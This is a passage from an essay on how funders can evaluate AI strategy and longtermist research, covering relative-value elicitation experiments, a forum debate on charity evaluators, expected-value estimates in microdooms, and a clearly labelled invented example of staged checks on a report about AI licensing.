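Chains of comparisons often gave very inconsistent results. Misha Yagudin's answers implied that one work was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he put the ratio at 33. Gavin Leech had tried to be consistent and mostly was, but one of his ratios was 10 by one chain and 50,000 by another.

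The researchers also disagreed about how much research varies in value. Fin Moorhouse rated the best work about 126,000 times as valuable as the worst, while Leech put the ratio at about 4 trillion. Leech defended a range of this size in the comments, arguing that a short wiki entry might have 100,000 times fewer readers than Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, concern a subject a thousand times less important and make a thousand times fewer new points, which would make it 100 billion times less valuable. This calculation assumes that value is proportional to each of the three factors. Another participant, Zhang, doubted that he had any useful intuition about such figures, since most of a work's effect depends on whether a few specific things happened, such as a funder making a better decision because of it.

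The rankings were much more consistent than the ratios, which is encouraging for a funder who only has to choose between projects of similar cost. But some of the comparisons were easy, such as Shannon's paper against a forum comment, and it would be harder to agree on a ranking of fifteen AI strategy reports.

A second experiment came closer to strategy research. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six people, four of whom had taken part in the first, to value nine grants. One was a $429,770 grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, and one participant gave it 71 per cent of the nine grants' total value. Participants valued the grants twice, once with the app and once by comparing grants within categories and then comparing the categories. This time they gave ranges, and in many cases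 a participant's two 90 per cent ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

After an hour's discussion, most of the ranges from different people overlapped, but overlapping ranges can still differ widely. For one grant, they included 48 to 90, −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000, when all nine grants together were supposed to be worth about 100. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, since people may have learned from one another or given in to social pressure. He had also chosen friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted, and had given them all the same briefing.

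For important decisions, Sempere prefers a third method, estimating each step between the grant and its effect. For the Oxford research, he guessed a 12 per cent chance of AGI before 2030, a 30 per cent chance that it would then be built in Britain, a 90 per cent chance that DeepMind would build it, and an improvement of five percentage points in the chance of a good outcome. Multiplying these figures gives a risk reduction of 0.16 percentage points. Sempere gives 0.081, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50 per cent chance of a good outcome. Readers can easily find this mistake because he wrote down the steps, but they could not find a similar one in an intuitive score of 71. However, he based the five-point estimate mostly on the group's founder having taken a senior job at DeepMind, which is evidence of influence rather than of sound research.

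### Whether outsiders can evaluate the work

None of these methods has become a regular service for donors. In *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a forum discussion about charities that try to improve the very long-term future, the person asking complains that funds in effect say "just trust us". One participant replied that evaluators can't really do better than judge people's track records and the quality of their reasoning, and that this is what the funds mean by asking for trust. No evaluator can observe how much a charity has reduced the risk of extinction, and any estimate will depend on the evaluator's worldview.

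Another participant argued that even rough calculations are better than this. He used a unit called the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe. If a campaign has a 4 per cent chance of getting a law passed, and the law would cut the risk by one percentage point, the expected reduction is 0.04 × 0.01, or 400 microdooms. He called the estimate terrible and pointed out that a badly run licensing body might instead raise the risk by five points.

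That admission makes the calculation more useful. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the law would do harm on that scale, the campaign's value drops from 400 to 160 microdooms, and if the chance is above one in six, the campaign does more harm than good on average. A funder who sees this knows to find out how licensing bodies fail before she pays anyone to lobby for one. The calculation is therefore a good way to find the next question. It is a poor way to rank charities, though, because the sceptic is right that such a total could mislead a donor who doesn't know how weak the inputs are.

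A third participant, who works on detecting pandemics early, objected that projects get good feedback on earlier steps, such as whether a method can recognise known viruses in a sample. The sceptic answered that getting from there to a lower risk of catastrophe still takes many guesses. Strategy research has the same gap between its intermediate claims and its conclusions, but an evaluator still learns something important by showing that the first step failed.

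Participants also gave practical reasons why no such evaluator exists. A few large funders provide most of the money and have their own staff. The people who could do the evaluations usually prefer to do research or make grants. Many people in the field are friends, which discourages frank criticism. One person who had published long annual reviews of AI safety organisations stopped partly because the work became painful and he couldn't tell how many people it helped.

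Funders seem to have more than trust to rely on, though the sceptics are probably right that nobody can measure the final effect. An independent evaluator could check whether reports cite their sources accurately, whether old forecasts came true and whether grantees did what they had proposed, without deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is. Someone must first compile a track record, and Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor its large donors had done so.

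### A worked assessment of an invented report

The following example and all its figures are invented. A small institute publishes a report recommending that the US government require a licence to train the most capable AI models. The report estimates that licensing would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 10 to 7 per cent. A funder pays the institute $300,000 a year and decides each year whether to continue. Everyone's time costs $100 an hour.

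| When | What the funder can check | Cost | What should stop renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Arithmetic, the 20 most important sources, four independent reviews (one by an opponent of licensing) | $7,500 | Invented or badly misrepresented sources; a fatal error that the authors refuse to correct |
| One year | Ten forecasts that the authors recorded at the start, and interviews with officials | $7,000 | Forecasts far worse than the stated confidence, with no change of view; forecasts rewritten after the event |
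| Five years | What happened where governments tried licensing, and a review by people who did not make the grant | $40,000 | Licensing failed in the way critics predicted, and the authors recommend it unchanged |

In the first month, a staff member notices an inconsistency in the report, which says that a licence would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 7. The report also says that half of the risk comes from American developers and that a licence would prevent a quarter of the catastrophes they would cause. Those figures give a reduction of only 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.25 percentage points, to 8.75 per cent. The funder should ask for a correction and check whether the recommendation still holds. An honest correction is a good sign, so the error alone is no reason to stop. A reviewer's dislike of licensing is no reason either, unless the reviewer identifies a fault that others can confirm.

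Whether the first check is worth $7,500 depends on how many reports are fatally flawed. Suppose the reviews catch half of the fatally flawed reports and wrongly condemn 5 per cent of the sound ones. Suppose also that further work is worthless if it comes from a team whose report was fatally flawed, and worth twice its cost if the team's report was sound. If 20 per cent of reports are fatally flawed, the funder saves an average of $30,000 by stopping bad work, loses $12,000 by stopping good work and pays $7,500 for the check, for a net gain of $10,500. She breaks even if about 14 per cent of reports are fatally flawed.

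By the end of the year, the ten forecasts have resolved. The authors gave each an 80 per cent chance, on questions such as whether a committee would vote on a bill and whether a named company would publish its security rules. A well-calibrated team is about 7 times as likely to see exactly eight come true as a team whose 80 per cent forecasts come true only half the time. The badly calibrated team is about 9 times as likely to see exactly five come true. Both figures assume that the questions are independent, so the funder should choose questions with different causes. She should also have somebody other than the authors or the grant investigator score the forecasts.

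The interviews are evidence only of influence, so the funder shouldn't stop renewal just because no bill has passed.

After five years, the most useful evidence would come from a country or state that had introduced licences. The funder could find out whether the regulator hired competent staff, whether developers just above the threshold protected their models better than those just below it, and whether companies moved abroad. With perhaps a dozen developers to compare, only large differences would be informative. If no government has tried licensing, the money would be better spent studying licences in another dangerous industry. Either way, the funder still won't know whether the risk by 2050 fell by 1.25 percentage points, by 3 or not at all.

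The three checks together cost $54,500, or 3.6 per cent of the $1.5 million needed for five years of funding. The funder should write down the reasons for stopping before she makes the first grant, since by the fifth year she will know the authors well and find it easy to believe they were early rather than wrong. A small funder can't afford the whole programme. The first month's checks alone would cost 22 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant, so for a grant of that size it would make more sense to check the arithmetic and a few sources, and save full reviews for reports that officials seem likely to act on.
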